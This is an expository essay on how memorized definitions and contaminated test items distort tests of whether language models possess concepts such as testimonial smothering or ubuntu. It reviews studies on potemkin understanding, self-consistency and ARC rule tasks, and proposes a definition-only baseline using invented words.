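# Memorized definitions and contaminated test items in tests of whether a language model has a concept

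## Concept tests and the two ways memorized text distorts them

A concept test is a set of questions for finding out whether a person or a computer system has a particular concept, such as *haiku*, *sunk cost* or *betrayal*. Teachers have long given such tests to students, and researchers now give them to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. That training text often contains the concept's definition and standard examples, sometimes with the answers attached. A model can then score well because it remembers the text, and the score alone does not show how much memory contributed.

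The questions come in several forms. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) gave seven models four kinds of task on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models had to define each concept and classify examples, for instance by judging whether two words make a slant rhyme. They had to generate examples under constraints, such as a game with a set number of players in which particular players have a strictly dominant strategy. They also had to edit examples, for instance by filling in the missing section of a haiku so that it is still a haiku.

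Testers ask about particular haiku in order to draw a conclusion about all the cases they didn't ask about. This usually works with people because, as Mancoridis and colleagues explain, people misunderstand concepts in a small number of systematic ways. Someone who thinks a haiku runs 5-8-5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to expose the mistake.

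They define an *interpretation* of a concept as a function *f* that takes any relevant piece of text, such as a proposed definition or example, and returns 1 for valid or 0 for invalid. One interpretation, *f\**, is correct. People hold only a limited set of interpretations, *F<sub>h</sub>*. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions *S* such that any *f* in *F<sub>h</sub>* that agrees with *f\** on everything in *S* is identical to *f\**. For many concepts, a good definition is a keystone by itself. For example, we trust that a person who can clearly define a haiku knows what a haiku is. Keystones also work for language models if models can misunderstand a concept only in the ways people do. Nothing about their training ensures this, and the same researchers found models that defined concepts correctly and then misapplied them.

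### What it takes to have a concept

In their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Concepts*, Margolis and Laurence (2023) describe concepts as the building blocks of thoughts. To think that somebody broke a promise, you need the concept of a promise. The *extension* of a concept is the set of cases to which it applies, so the extension of *elm* is all the elms. Treating the extension as a definite set is an idealization, because most ordinary words have borderline cases. It is still useful, because a classification question has a right answer only if there is some fact about what belongs in the set. A definition is an attempt to state the rule that determines what belongs.

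Philosophers disagree about how much of a concept's extension a person must get right to possess the concept. The best-known argument for a low bar is in *Individualism and the mental* (Burge, 1979). Burge imagines a patient with many true beliefs about arthritis, including that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that stiff joints are a symptom. He also believes that it has now spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, and the patient gives up the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh. It is natural to say that he was mistaken about arthritis. But to be mistaken about arthritis, he must have been thinking about arthritis, so he had the concept all along, even though he did not know its dictionary definition.

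Burge then imagines a community where doctors and dictionaries also use "arthritis" for other rheumatoid ailments, including the one in the patient's thigh. The patient has the same body, history and pains, and he utters the same words. But his word no longer means arthritis, and the belief he expresses with it is no longer a false belief about arthritis. Only the society differs, so Burge concludes that society helps determine what the patient thinks.

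Hilary Putnam had made a related point about words a few years earlier. He said he could not tell an elm from a beech and that his ideas of the two trees were exactly alike. His word "elm" still applied to all elms and no beeches, because other speakers rely on experts who can tell the trees apart, and so did he. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labor. Together the two examples support the view that a person can have a concept through *deference*, by using a word as a member of a community and leaving it to others to say where it applies.

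Greenberg (2007) writes in *Incomplete Understanding, Deference, and the Content of Thought* that Burge's arguments have convinced most philosophers that a thinker can use a concept in thought without having mastered it. Abath (2020), in *Incomplete Understanding of Concepts and Knowing in Part What Something Is*, quotes a dissenter, the philosopher Kent Bach, who said he had no idea what understanding a concept could be beyond possessing it.

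Christopher Peacocke's *A Study of Concepts* (1992) requires much more for having a concept. Ludwig (1994), in a review of the book titled *Blueprint for a Science of Mind*, gives its basic principle, which is that a correct account of the abilities of someone who has mastered a concept is also a complete account of the concept. For example, a thinker has the concept expressed by "and" if she finds it compelling to infer "*p* and *q*" from *p* and *q* separately, and to infer each of them from "*p* and *q*", without deriving those steps from anything else. Having the concept *red* includes being disposed, in suitable conditions, to judge that a thing one sees is red. On Peacocke's account, these habits of judgement also fix the concept's extension, because a concept refers to whatever makes the judgements and inferences correct.

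Peacocke replies to the arthritis case by distinguishing possessing a concept from meeting the looser conditions under which we may truthfully attribute it to someone. As Abath quotes him, we can attribute the concept *red* to a person if they sincerely assert some sentence containing the word, know at least that it is a color word, and defer to other speakers in using it. On this account, the patient meets similar conditions for *arthritis* but does not possess the concept.

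That may be too strict. Verdejo (2018), in *Fully Understanding Concept Possession*, argues that people possess indefinitely many concepts they only partly understand, and notes that Peacocke himself seems to have moved toward this view in later work.

What would a recited definition prove? I use *recited definition* to mean a definition that a model reproduces from its training text, closely or in other words.

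On the deference view, a correct definition proves very little. Burge's patient had the concept of arthritis without knowing its definition, so having a concept doesn't require that knowledge. A correct definition is more than the minimal knowledge Peacocke requires for attributing a concept, but it doesn't show whether the model asserts anything sincerely or defers to anyone. A model that changes its answer when a user objects might do so whoever objects and whatever the objection, rather than deferring to the people who use the concept. A model that met all the conditions would have the concept but, like the patient, could still wrongly believe that arthritis can occur in the thigh.

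Verdejo reports that Peacocke equates possessing a concept with knowing the condition that something must meet to fall under it. The thinker need not be able to put this knowledge into words, as Verdejo also points out, and in Peacocke's examples it consists largely in what the thinker is disposed to infer and judge. A good definition states the condition, which makes it look like better evidence at first, but on this view a model that produced it without those dispositions would not possess the concept.

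A test designer does not have to settle this dispute. People who want to rely on a model's verdicts need to know whether those verdicts are right, and deference doesn't establish that. The useful sense of *concept possession* for a test is therefore the ability to apply a concept correctly, including to unfamiliar cases. This is close to Peacocke's view but doesn't require full mastery. Verdejo would call this ability understanding and reserve "possession" for something a thinker either has or lacks. Abath's proposal fits test scores better because he treats having the concept of arthritis as knowing what arthritis is, which a person can do partially, and better or worse than someone else.

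### How definitions and cases get into a model

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers. In *pretraining*, the first main stage of training, a program feeds the network text from web pages, books, encyclopedias and journal articles. The network repeatedly predicts the next word or piece of a word, and the program adjusts the numbers to make the actual continuation slightly more likely. An encyclopedia's opening sentence may appear on dozens of other sites. Training on each copy shifts the numbers in the same direction, until the model can reproduce or paraphrase the sentence on request, even though it has no stored articles to consult.

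Models can memorize worked examples in the same way. A textbook tells a story and then names the concept it illustrates, so a model that learns to continue the passage learns the answer along with the story. If a tester later uses that story, the question and its answer were already in the training data. *Contamination* is the presence of test items, or their equivalents, in a model's training data. Equivalents count because a reworded story can have the same answer, and a search for the original wording will miss it.

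To guard against this in their literary questions, Mancoridis and colleagues wrote some examples themselves and took others from poetry competitions held after each model's training data ended. A model could not have memorized a verdict on a poem that did not yet exist, but it could still have memorized the definition of a sonnet.

### Testimonial smothering

The American philosopher Kristie Dotson introduced the term *testimonial smothering* in "Tracking Epistemic Violence, Tracking Practices of Silencing", a 2011 article in the journal *Hypatia*. The article is about how audiences silence members of oppressed groups who try to tell them something. In testimonial smothering, the speaker sees that her listeners are unwilling or unable to take in part of what she has to say, so she herself trims her account to what they have shown they can handle.

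Dotson gives three conditions, which *'Testimonial Throttling' and Epistemic Injustice* quotes from her article:

1. What the speaker has to say is "unsafe and risky".
2. Her listeners have shown her that they are testimonially incompetent about that subject. A competent audience can follow what the speaker says, grasp what she intends by it, and notice when it has failed to understand.
3. Their incompetence comes, or seems to come, from "pernicious ignorance". Dotson means a dependable gap in knowledge, as opposed to a passing lapse, that harms someone in the situation at hand.

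Dotson uses the word "must" in all three, which makes it natural to read every condition as necessary. Whoever writes the answer key (the verdicts used to score the model) has to decide whether to adopt that reading.

*Testimonial smothering and domestic violence disclosure in clinical contexts* provides a published case. It observes that many women with a history of domestic violence keep it from healthcare practitioners who might be able to help, and argues that ill people with such histories are vulnerable to testimonial smothering. This is a later application of Dotson's concept, not one of her own examples. A test writer could turn it into a story in which a woman sees a doctor about her headaches and hints that things are bad at home. The doctor remarks that all couples fight, and she describes the headaches but doesn't mention the beatings. Whether this is testimonial smothering depends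 on details that the story should supply, such as what she risks by speaking and whether the remark reflects a settled ignorance about domestic violence.

### Remembering the definition and remembering the case

A model might list Dotson's three conditions and then correctly say that the woman in the doctor's office smothered her testimony. It could have produced either answer from memory, though memory would work differently in each case.

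If the model recalls the definition, its score on the definition task is almost no evidence of whether it can apply the concept. The effect on classification is less clear. A model might check the story against each remembered condition and reach the right verdict by careful reading, which is a real ability that students also use in exams. But any competent reader could do the same after seeing the three conditions for the first time, so success on an easy story may reflect general reading skill more than familiarity with the concept.

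If the model recalls the case, it may not need the conditions. When its training text presents women who keep quiet about violence in a clinic as an example of testimonial smothering, the model can label the story correctly from that association alone. This inflates classification scores most directly. It can also inflate generation scores, because a model asked to invent an example can return a published one. Editing scores are less likely to be inflated, unless the literature discusses the same change that the tester asks for.

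A model can recall a definition without recalling the test case, or the reverse, and a remedy for one may not fix the other. A new story prevents the model from recalling the case, but the model can still recall the definition. Removing the definition task stops the model from earning points directly by reciting a definition, but it can still recall the verdict on a familiar story.

### Why rare concepts suffer from both

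*Betrayal*, by comparison, is common in novels, court reports and forum quarrels, most of which never define it or even use the word. Training on these texts exposes a model to the concept in a huge variety of situations, and no single text matters much.

A *minority moral concept* is one that is used mainly by a small or marginalized community and is rare in general text. One example, testimonial smothering, is rare even for an academic term. Writing that uses the term goes back to one article by Dotson, and later authors tend to restate her conditions and apply them to a new setting. A model that can define the term has probably learned some version of her definition. A tester who wants cases with settled verdicts will look in the same few articles, so those articles can supply the definition the model recites, the test cases and the answer key.

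Because the literature is so small, a loose summary also has a lot of influence. In the abstract of *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism*, Joly Chock and Matheson write that smothering occurs when a speaker limits her testimony because of a reasonable risk that the audience will misunderstand or misapply it. This wording omits pernicious ignorance, so it would count a physicist who leaves the equations out of a talk to schoolchildren as smothering her testimony, which is plainly not what Dotson meant. A model that learned the concept from the abstract could accurately repeat a published definition and still misclassify the physicist's case.

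Rarity can also make memorization less likely, because a model may be unable to recall anything useful from a text that appeared only once or twice in its training data. Scarce sources make overlap between training text and test likely, but a tester still has to check whether a given model remembers the overlapping text.

*Ubuntu*, by contrast, is a word from the Nguni languages of southern Africa for an ethical outlook centered on community and shared humanity. English-language writers usually explain it with the slogan "a person is a person through other persons". Calling it a minority concept is awkward because millions of people in the region know it, but discussion of it makes up a small part of general English text, where the word often refers to a computer operating system instead.

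The slogan is easy to memorize, but few cases can be decided from it. Suppose a young engineer can pay either her cousin's school fees or her own daughter's, or a villager learns that his brother has taken money from the burial fund and has to choose between reporting him and settling the matter within the family. People who take ubuntu seriously may have a good deal to say about both cases, but they can't deduce it from the slogan. A model that remembers the three conditions for testimonial smothering can judge many stories by checking whether each condition is met. But a model that gets the ubuntu cases right must be using something besides the slogan, which could be a grasp of the concept or a discussion of the same dilemma that it has already read.

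## Why a correct definition is weak evidence

Unlike the ubuntu slogan, the definition of a haiku is enough to decide nearly every case, and a model that knows the definition could check any poem against it line by line. Mancoridis and colleagues found that models often get such cases wrong even when they know the definition.

### Why an exam that works for people can fail for models

A keystone exposes every human misunderstanding of a concept, and it does the same for models if they misunderstand only in the ways people do. Let *F<sub>l</sub>* be the set of interpretations that language models can have, and suppose it is the same as *F<sub>h</sub>*. Any interpretation a model has is then one that a person could have. The only such interpretation that agrees with *f\** on every keystone question is *f\** itself, so a model that answers all of them correctly understands the concept.

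If models can have interpretations that no person has, the last step fails. A model might say that a haiku has 5-7-5 syllables and then accept every three-line poem that mentions a frog. No person who gave that definition would make this mistake, so exam designers would not think to check for it. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages of legend, and call each case the model gets wrong a *potemkin*. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to write a rhyme that fit it, and then correctly judged that its own words did not rhyme.

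A model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should still get about 95% on other questions of the same kind, regardless of what it understands. But people who read the score usually care about some other task, and to predict performance on that task from the score, they need to assume there are no potemkins.

The framework also needs definitions to be keystones for people, which is doubtful, since students memorize definitions for exams and then can't use them. Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipate this, granting that we might not trust a student who can state the quadratic formula until we have seen her apply it a few times. So they ran a simulation in which a model had to define the concept and correctly classify several examples to pass, and then checked whether it could classify ten more. Requiring more correct classifications to pass improved the results only modestly.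 This is a good reply for models, but it leaves open how people would do.

### The size of the gap

The seven models came from six developers, and each defined all 32 concepts. The researchers graded the 224 definitions themselves and judged 94.2% of them correct. They then calculated the *potemkin rate*, which is the share of a model's answers that were wrong when it used concepts it had defined correctly. They doubled this share for classification because guessing gets half of yes-or-no questions right, so a classification rate of 1 means that the model did no better than chance.

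| Task | Potemkin rate | Answers wrong | Answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 0.55 | 27.5% | 72.5% |
| Generating | 0.40 | 40% | 60% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% | 60% |

Classification has the worst potemkin rate, 0.55, but also the highest plain accuracy. The potemkin rate is rescaled against chance, so 0.55 means that models made 55% as many errors as they would have by flipping a coin. This is easy to misread as meaning that models misclassified most examples. Plain accuracy is useful too, because it shows how often a user would get a wrong verdict.

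Critics can get the rescaling wrong too. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, halves all three rates to get errors of 0.28, 0.20 and 0.20. Only the first is right, because Mancoridis and colleagues never doubled the other two. Their results by domain confirm this. GPT-4o wrote nine examples of game theory concepts and has a rate of 0.78, which matches seven wrong out of nine. Halving that rate would imply 3.5 wrong examples, which is impossible.

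The 94.2% figure matters as much as the error rates. Pick a model and a concept at random from the study. Let *A* be the event that the model can apply the concept well, by whatever standard you like, and *D* the event that it defines the concept correctly. Then

*P*(*A* | *D*) = *P*(*A* and *D*) / *P*(*D*) ≤ *P*(*A*) / 0.942.

If you thought there was a 60% chance that the model could apply the concept, a correct definition should raise your estimate to 64% at most, because nearly all the models' definitions were correct. A wrong definition might be stronger evidence, but the models produced only about 13.

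Error rates also differ widely between domains, which the averages don't show. In game theory, Google's Gemini-2.0 and Alibaba's Qwen2-VL failed every time they had to construct a game under constraints, yet DeepSeek-R1 misclassified only about 9% of the games it was shown. For psychological biases, the models did better at generating examples than at classifying them. All seven misclassified between 31% and 41% of the examples, but none got more than 27% wrong when generating its own, and Anthropic's Claude-3.5 got none wrong. These generation rates come from about ten answers per model, so a single mistake changes them a lot.

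Moral concepts are probably more like the biases than the games, since applying them also means judging people's conduct from a description. A test that only asks the model to invent examples of a moral concept could therefore overstate how well the model can apply it. The model can choose an easy case when it invents an example, but in a classification item it has to judge whatever case the tester picked.

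### Hard items, disputed verdicts and missing people

Those classification items for psychological biases are the weakest part of the study. The researchers took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. For each post, three psychologists hired through a freelancing site decided whether the writer showed each of two biases. In one post, a 19-year-old man complains that his girlfriend guards her phone and never shows him her photos, and he wonders whether she even likes him. I can imagine sensible psychologists disagreeing about whether he shows *naive cynicism*, the bias of assuming that other people act from selfish motives. The majority vote became the correct answer, so a two-to-one split counted as much as a unanimous verdict, and a model that sided with the minority was marked wrong.

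The doubling is also harder to justify here. For literary techniques and game theory, each concept had five true and five false examples, so 50% accuracy is a natural baseline. Nothing guaranteed that the psychologists would find a bias in half the posts. If they found one in only a third, a model could score 67% by always answering no.

The finding holds without the Reddit posts. Models still misclassified 20% to 33% of the literary examples and 9% to 27% of the games, and the correct labels for these are mostly easier to defend. For example, arithmetic can show whether two players have a strictly dominant strategy.

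Mancoridis and colleagues did not measure how people do on the same tasks, which is a more serious gap. They answer the worry that the tasks are too hard with examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make. But they selected those examples to illustrate the point, so the examples show that models make some inhuman mistakes, but not what share of the 27.5% or the 40% is of that kind.

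Some of the tasks look hard. One prompt requires a three-by-three game with an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes (outcomes where no player can do better without another doing worse), and it may also require every number in the table to be different. An economics student who can define Pareto optimality could easily slip on the first attempt. The LessWrong post also calls for a human baseline, and its author guesses, plausibly, that people's rate would probably be below 20-30%. Anyone who builds a concept test can measure this rate by giving competent users of the concept the definition task and then the same items.

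### When a model rejects its own examples

A model might misclassify haiku because it consistently applies a slightly wrong idea of them, or because it has no stable idea of them at all. To distinguish these cases, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate query, each model judged whether its own text was an example. They doubled the rate of disagreement to get a score where 0 means perfect agreement and 1 means chance.

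The overall score was 0.22, so a model's answers contradicted each other about 11% of the time. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.03. GPT-4o scored 0.64, which means its answers were inconsistent on nearly a third of its own texts. On game theory, Claude-3.5 scored 1.04, slightly worse than chance.

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the failures reflect incoherence as well as mistaken ideas. This conclusion fits GPT-4o better than it fits DeepSeek-R1, which disagreed with only 2% of its own texts but misclassified about 24% of the examples in the main study. The difference may be partly because a model's own examples are easier to judge, but a model with a coherent and wrong idea of a concept would produce the same pattern.

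They also built an automated procedure that needs no human graders. It starts with a question from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. If the model answers correctly, it writes and answers five more questions on the same concept. It also writes a version of each answer with a subtle error. The model then grades the answers, and any grade that differs from the expected one counts as a potemkin.

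In one case, Claude was asked how two people were related if one person's father and the other's mother had grandfathers who were brothers. It correctly answered that they were third cousins, then graded its answer as wrong. The researchers argue that any such disagreement means the model has misunderstood something, either in answering or in grading. The procedure misses the misunderstanding when the model grades its own wrong answer as correct, so they call the result, 0.62 after doubling, a lower bound.

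I think "lower bound" is too strong a term. The grading prompt requires completely correct reasoning, so the model might reject a good answer over a clumsy explanation. A model might also fail to plant a real error when asked to and then correctly accept the answer, which the procedure would count against it. The two measures also differ on which models are worst, so they don't measure the same thing. Gemini-2.0 had one of the lower incoherence scores, 0.09, and the highest lower bound, 0.86, while Claude-3.5 had the second-highest incoherence score and the smallest lower bound.

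### Consistent models can be consistently wrong

All of these models are now old. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, applied the self-checking idea to ten later models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, though they kept GPT-4o as well. They drew 491 concepts from questions in five benchmarks by having the models name the concept behind each question. In each of twelve kinds of test, a model produces something meant to have a stated property, then judges whether it does. They call the rate of agreement *generator-evaluator self-consistency*.

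The scores are raw rates *C* rescaled to (*C* − *p*)/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agreement expected by chance, so that tests with different chances of accidental agreement can be compared. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Averaged over the models, examples scored 0.89, meaning the models confirmed about 94% of the examples they had written. Non-examples scored 0.67, or about 84% confirmed. The prompts asked for examples other than the standard textbook ones, which makes it harder to pass by repeating a published case.

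Together, those two tests give about 11% disagreement, the same as the incoherence test a year earlier. The concepts and prompts were different, so the match doesn't show that nothing has improved. The prompts evidently matter a great deal. GPT-4o had the worst incoherence score in 2025, but in the new study it came close to perfect agreement on several of the tests about examples and properties. Mistral Large scored −0.44 on non-examples, which means it confirmed only about 28% of them. The question was whether the text was "an invalid example" of the concept, and that confusing phrase may have caused some of the disagreement. Randomness also accounts for some of it. When the researchers repeated 200 of the tests five times each, about 8% of the judgements differed from the most common one.

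Models did worst when they had to give a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then say whether the reasoning was incomplete. In the prompt's example, the reasoning is that 11 must be the prime number on a list because 2 and 3 don't divide it, which leaves out 5. The average score was −0.08, so models recognized their own deliberate omissions slightly less often than they would have by guessing.

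Even if all these scores had been perfect, the models could still have been wrong every time, because the scores measure only consistency. A person who believes that haiku run 5-8-5, for example, will write a 5-8-5 poem and then confirm that it is a haiku. Mancoridis and Hitzig studied how consistency relates to error in medicine. They counted how often each model repeated a set of physician-confirmed mistakes that language models had made on clinical cases. They compared this with the model's self-consistency on the same concepts, controlling for its accuracy on medical exam questions, which averaged 90%.

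Models that scored 0.1 higher on consistency had about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake. This estimate depends almost entirely on differences between ten models, and it was only moderately significant when the researchers accounted for that (*p* = 0.036). It also shrank substantially when they left out the test of incomplete reasoning. I wouldn't conclude that consistency makes models worse.

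For a tester, the comparison within each model matters more. When Mancoridis and Hitzig compared concepts within the same model, its consistency about a concept did not help them predict whether it would make mistakes about that concept (the coefficient fell from 1.116 to 0.147, with *p* = 0.66). So a self-consistency test can expose an unstable grasp of testimonial smothering, but a model that passes it may still be wrong about which cases count, and only an answer key can show that.

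### Writing a rule and then breaking it

In every study discussed so far, the models had probably read the definition. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested rules that models had to work out for themselves, using puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few colored input grids and the output grid for each, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid.

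Besides solving the puzzle, five models had to do five other things with each rule:

- define it, by writing a program that carries it out
- classify five pairs of grids as following the rule or not
- generate a new pair that follows it
- edit a faulty pair so that it follows the rule
- invert it, by finding an input that would produce a given output

On 400 public puzzles, the models produced the right output grid 63% to 89% of the time, but they passed all five of the other tasks on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles. Part of this drop comes from requiring five passes instead of one. A model that passed each task 85% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 44% of the time. The models did better than independence would imply, since a puzzle that is easy for one task tends to be easy for the others.

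Because the definition is a program, a computer can run it and compare the result with the model's other answers. Beger and colleagues report that a correct program agreed with another of the model's answers 99.1% of the time when that answer was also correct, but only 21.1% of the time when it was wrong. They take this as direct evidence that models contradict rules they have correctly written out.

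The 21.1% is less serious than it sounds, because a wrong answer can hardly agree with a correct program. On a yes-or-no question they agree only when the program, which has passed the puzzle's own examples, is wrong about the new pair. A more useful measure is how often a model goes wrong at all after writing a correct program, which we can calculate from the counts in the paper. On the public puzzles, models with a correct program misjudged about 7% of the pairs, generated a faulty pair 16% of the time and failed at inversion 10% of the time. A model that always answered "invalid" would have misjudged about 29% of the pairs, so these models were using the rule, though with lapses.

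Some developers are known to have trained models on the public puzzles, so Beger and colleagues wrote 50 new ones. On these, the error rates after a correct program rose to about 19%, 40% and 30%, though the last two rates come from only 128 attempts each. The researchers estimate that the new puzzles are also harder, so we can't attribute the whole rise to the models' unfamiliarity with them.

They took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five tasks and tried ten fresh versions of each. For 15 of the puzzles, the model failed at least one fresh version. One success with a concept is therefore weak evidence that the model has it, even when the success covers several tasks. They also found that the most convincing wrong pairs came from people. On the new puzzles, the models accepted between 47% and 71% of the mistakes that humans had made or designed, far more than most kinds of computer-made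 error. Someone writing false cases of a moral concept might start from mistakes that students of the concept actually make.

They also argue that a tester should use a fixed budget on different tasks rather than on repeating one. Five different tasks exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for one task repeated five times. That difference depends heavily on the generation task. Without it, the figures are 15.0% and 14.4%, so I think the advice is sensible but poorly supported.

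These models mostly ran with little compute for reasoning, which affects their results. When the researchers switched off extended reasoning in Claude Opus 4.6, the share of public puzzles on which it passed all five tasks fell from 38% to 22%. The size of the gap depends on the model and the setting, so a rate measured for one can't be assumed to hold for another.

### Moral values in the abstract and in particular cases

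*Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (Nunes, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to compare the moral views that models endorse in general with what they say about particular cases. It used two instruments from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that traces moral judgements to a few basic concerns, such as care, fairness, loyalty and authority.

In the first instrument, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, people rate how relevant certain considerations are to their moral decisions. One authority item, given as an example in *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023), is whether someone "conformed to the traditions of society". In the second instrument, people read short vignettes and rate how wrong the behavior is. In an authority vignette quoted in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a girl ignores her father's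 orders and takes the car after her curfew.

Nunes and colleagues got usable answers from only two of the four models they tried, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. Araujo (2025), one of the four researchers, reports on his blog that both models were reasonably consistent within each instrument compared with people, but that the values they endorsed on the questionnaire conflicted with their ratings of the vignettes. The researchers called this hypocrisy. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites this hypocrisy as a sign that models' moral representations can be brittle. It also cites work showing that researchers can identify the moral foundations from a model's internal activity.

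The study is now mainly of historical interest, and it doesn't quite measure concept possession. The vignette calls for a rating of how serious the girl's disobedience is, whereas a concept test would call for a judgment of whether she disobeyed at all. Someone can think authority matters a great deal and still regard a broken curfew as trivial. Similarly, a model could recognize every case of disloyalty and still rate them all harmless.

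*Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) looked for contradictions among a model's answers within a single school of ethics. Three models answered moral questions from the standpoint of deontology (which judges acts by rules), utilitarianism (by consequences) or virtue ethics (by character). Each scenario came in three versions that described the same situation with different framing. Language-model agents and human annotators translated the answers into formal logic, and the researchers compared the translations in pairs. The share of contradictory pairs ranged from negligible to 78%, depending on the school and the scenario.

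This is worrying, but the upper figure is easy to overinterpret. The models were small, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, and anyone can download them. Three versions of a scenario give only three pairs to compare, so each rate depends on few comparisons. The versions also raised slightly different moral tensions, so a careful person might have good reasons to answer them differently. Two compatible answers can also become contradictory if the translation drops a qualification such as "unless someone would be harmed".

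Neither moral study asks a model to define a concept and then scores its verdicts on cases against an answer key. So far, the best evidence that a model can define a concept correctly but misapply it comes from work on poems, games, biases and puzzles. It is reasonable to expect the same gap for *betrayal* or *testimonial smothering*, but a tester should measure it for the concept being tested rather than reuse a figure from another concept.

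### Other causes of the gap

A model that defines a haiku correctly and then accepts a bad one may have memorized the definition, but the mismatch alone doesn't prove it. The model may understand the rule and fail to apply it. Language models process text in chunks that often don't match syllables, so a model might know what a haiku is and still miscount. A definition can also be correct but not detailed enough to decide the case, and sometimes the answer key is wrong.

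The new ARC puzzles show most directly that a model can define a rule correctly and still misapply it without having memorized the definition. The puzzles' rules had not been published when the models were tested, so the models had to work out each rule from the examples. Models that worked out a rule correctly still made mistakes in applying it.

A model could also recite a definition and show no gap between that definition and its judgments, if it judged every story correctly by checking it against Dotson's remembered conditions. To find out whether a definition is recited, a tester has to compare it with the texts the model could have learned it from.

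## Measuring how much the definition alone can do

A careful reader who has just learned Dotson's three conditions for testimonial smothering could judge many stories of it correctly. The *definition-only baseline* is the score of such a reader, who gets the definition under an invented word and knows nothing else about the concept. If that reader gets 85% of a test right, a memorized definition and ordinary reading skill could explain a model's score of 85% under the real name. Unlike the potemkin rate, which counts the errors a model makes despite a correct definition, the baseline shows how many correct answers require only the definition.

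A tester can estimate the baseline in four steps:

1. Choose an invented word, such as "velmering", and ask the model what it means, to check that it has no meaning yet.
2. Take the definition from an encyclopedia or the founding paper, and replace the concept's name everywhere in the prompt.
3. Remove any worked examples that come with the definition.
4. Have the model judge each case in a fresh conversation, and score its verdicts against the answer key.

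Famous made-up words are a bad choice for these tests because a model may have already learned about them in training. *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a Llama-3 model that sometimes used what it had already learned about "wug", a word from a classic experiment with children. When asked to define the missing word in "he is always well-groomed", it produced "a type of wug".

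The real name is also easy to leave in by accident. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) replaced the names of political events with neutral labels, but some of the original names remained in the instructions and definitions. They warn that their results therefore don't isolate the effect of familiar names.

A test of the definition alone must leave out worked examples, because a model can match a new case to the most similar example and copy its label. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, added labelled examples to prompts for classifying political texts. On two of three datasets, a simple program that used no definition and copied the most common label among the examples achieved 74% to 93% of the resulting improvement.

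The baseline reader should normally be the model under test, so that both scores reflect the same reading skill. But a model that knows Dotson's work may recognize her conditions under any name, especially if the prompt keeps a distinctive phrase like "pernicious ignorance". The tester can replace such phrases with plain words and afterwards ask the model what the concept is usually called. If the model often answers correctly, people who have never heard of the concept would make a better baseline.

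This procedure is a proposal, although researchers have tried its parts. In the closest precedent, *Can Large Language Models Follow Concept Annotation Guidelines?*, Fonseca and Cohen (2023) had chat models sort sentences from chemistry papers and company reports into categories. In one condition they replaced the category names with words like "Snizzlewump" and kept the definitions. They were testing whether models follow instructions, so they didn't use the result to correct a concept test.

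### Comparing the baseline with two other scores

The baseline is most useful when compared with two other scores on the same cases, one from giving the model the real name without the definition and one from giving it both.

| Invented word with definition | Real name alone | Real name with definition | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | The definition decides the cases, so the model may have the concept or only the definition. |
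| High | Low | High | The model doesn't know the definition or doesn't use it, but can apply it when the prompt supplies it. |
| High | Low | Low | What the model associates with the name overrides the supplied definition. |
| Low | High | High | The model uses something outside the definition, either a grasp of the concept or a memory of the cases. |
| Low | Low | Low | The definition doesn't decide the cases, the model can't follow it, or the answer key is wrong. |

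Fonseca and Cohen's largest models mostly fit the top row. When given the definitions, they did about as well with the invented names as with the real ones. Across all the models, removing the definitions but keeping the real names lowered accuracy by an average of only 3.7% for the scientific sentences and 8.2% for the financial ones. A high score on those sentences could come from knowing the categories or from reading the definitions.

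A useful fourth condition presents the invented word with no definition. A model should do no better than chance here, and if it does well, the cases themselves reveal the answers. In Fonseca and Cohen's study, Llama-2-70B guessed at random in this condition, while GPT-3.5 declined to classify more than half the sentences.

Cases that the definition-only reader solves can't show whether a model has the concept or is only applying a definition, because the model would give the same answer either way. Let *b* be the probability that the definition-only reader gets a case right, and *p* the probability that a model with a fuller grasp of the concept does. Each correct answer multiplies the odds in favor of the fuller grasp by *p*/*b*. If the cases are independent and *p* is 1, ten correct answers multiply the odds by only about 1.7 when *b* is 0.95, but by 1,024 when *b* is 0.5.

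Suppose the baseline reader solves 24 of 30 yes-or-no cases. With the real name, the model solves the same 24 and three of the other six. Its score of 90% beats the baseline of 80%, but guessing would also get about three of those six right.

The easy cases are still useful, because a model that fails them under the real name isn't applying even the definition. The cases the baseline misses need more checking than the rest, because the answer key is more likely to be wrong about them. If the key is wrong about a case that the definition clearly decides, a good reader will be marked wrong every time.

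### Whether models follow a definition in the prompt

Unless the reader can follow definitions, a low baseline doesn't show that the definition leaves cases open. The simplest way to check this ability is to redefine a familiar word or symbol and ask a question that depends on the new meaning. An item from *Inverse Scaling* (2023) redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit. Larger models at that time often did worse than smaller ones on such items, and in more than half of the model families, the largest model did no better than chance.

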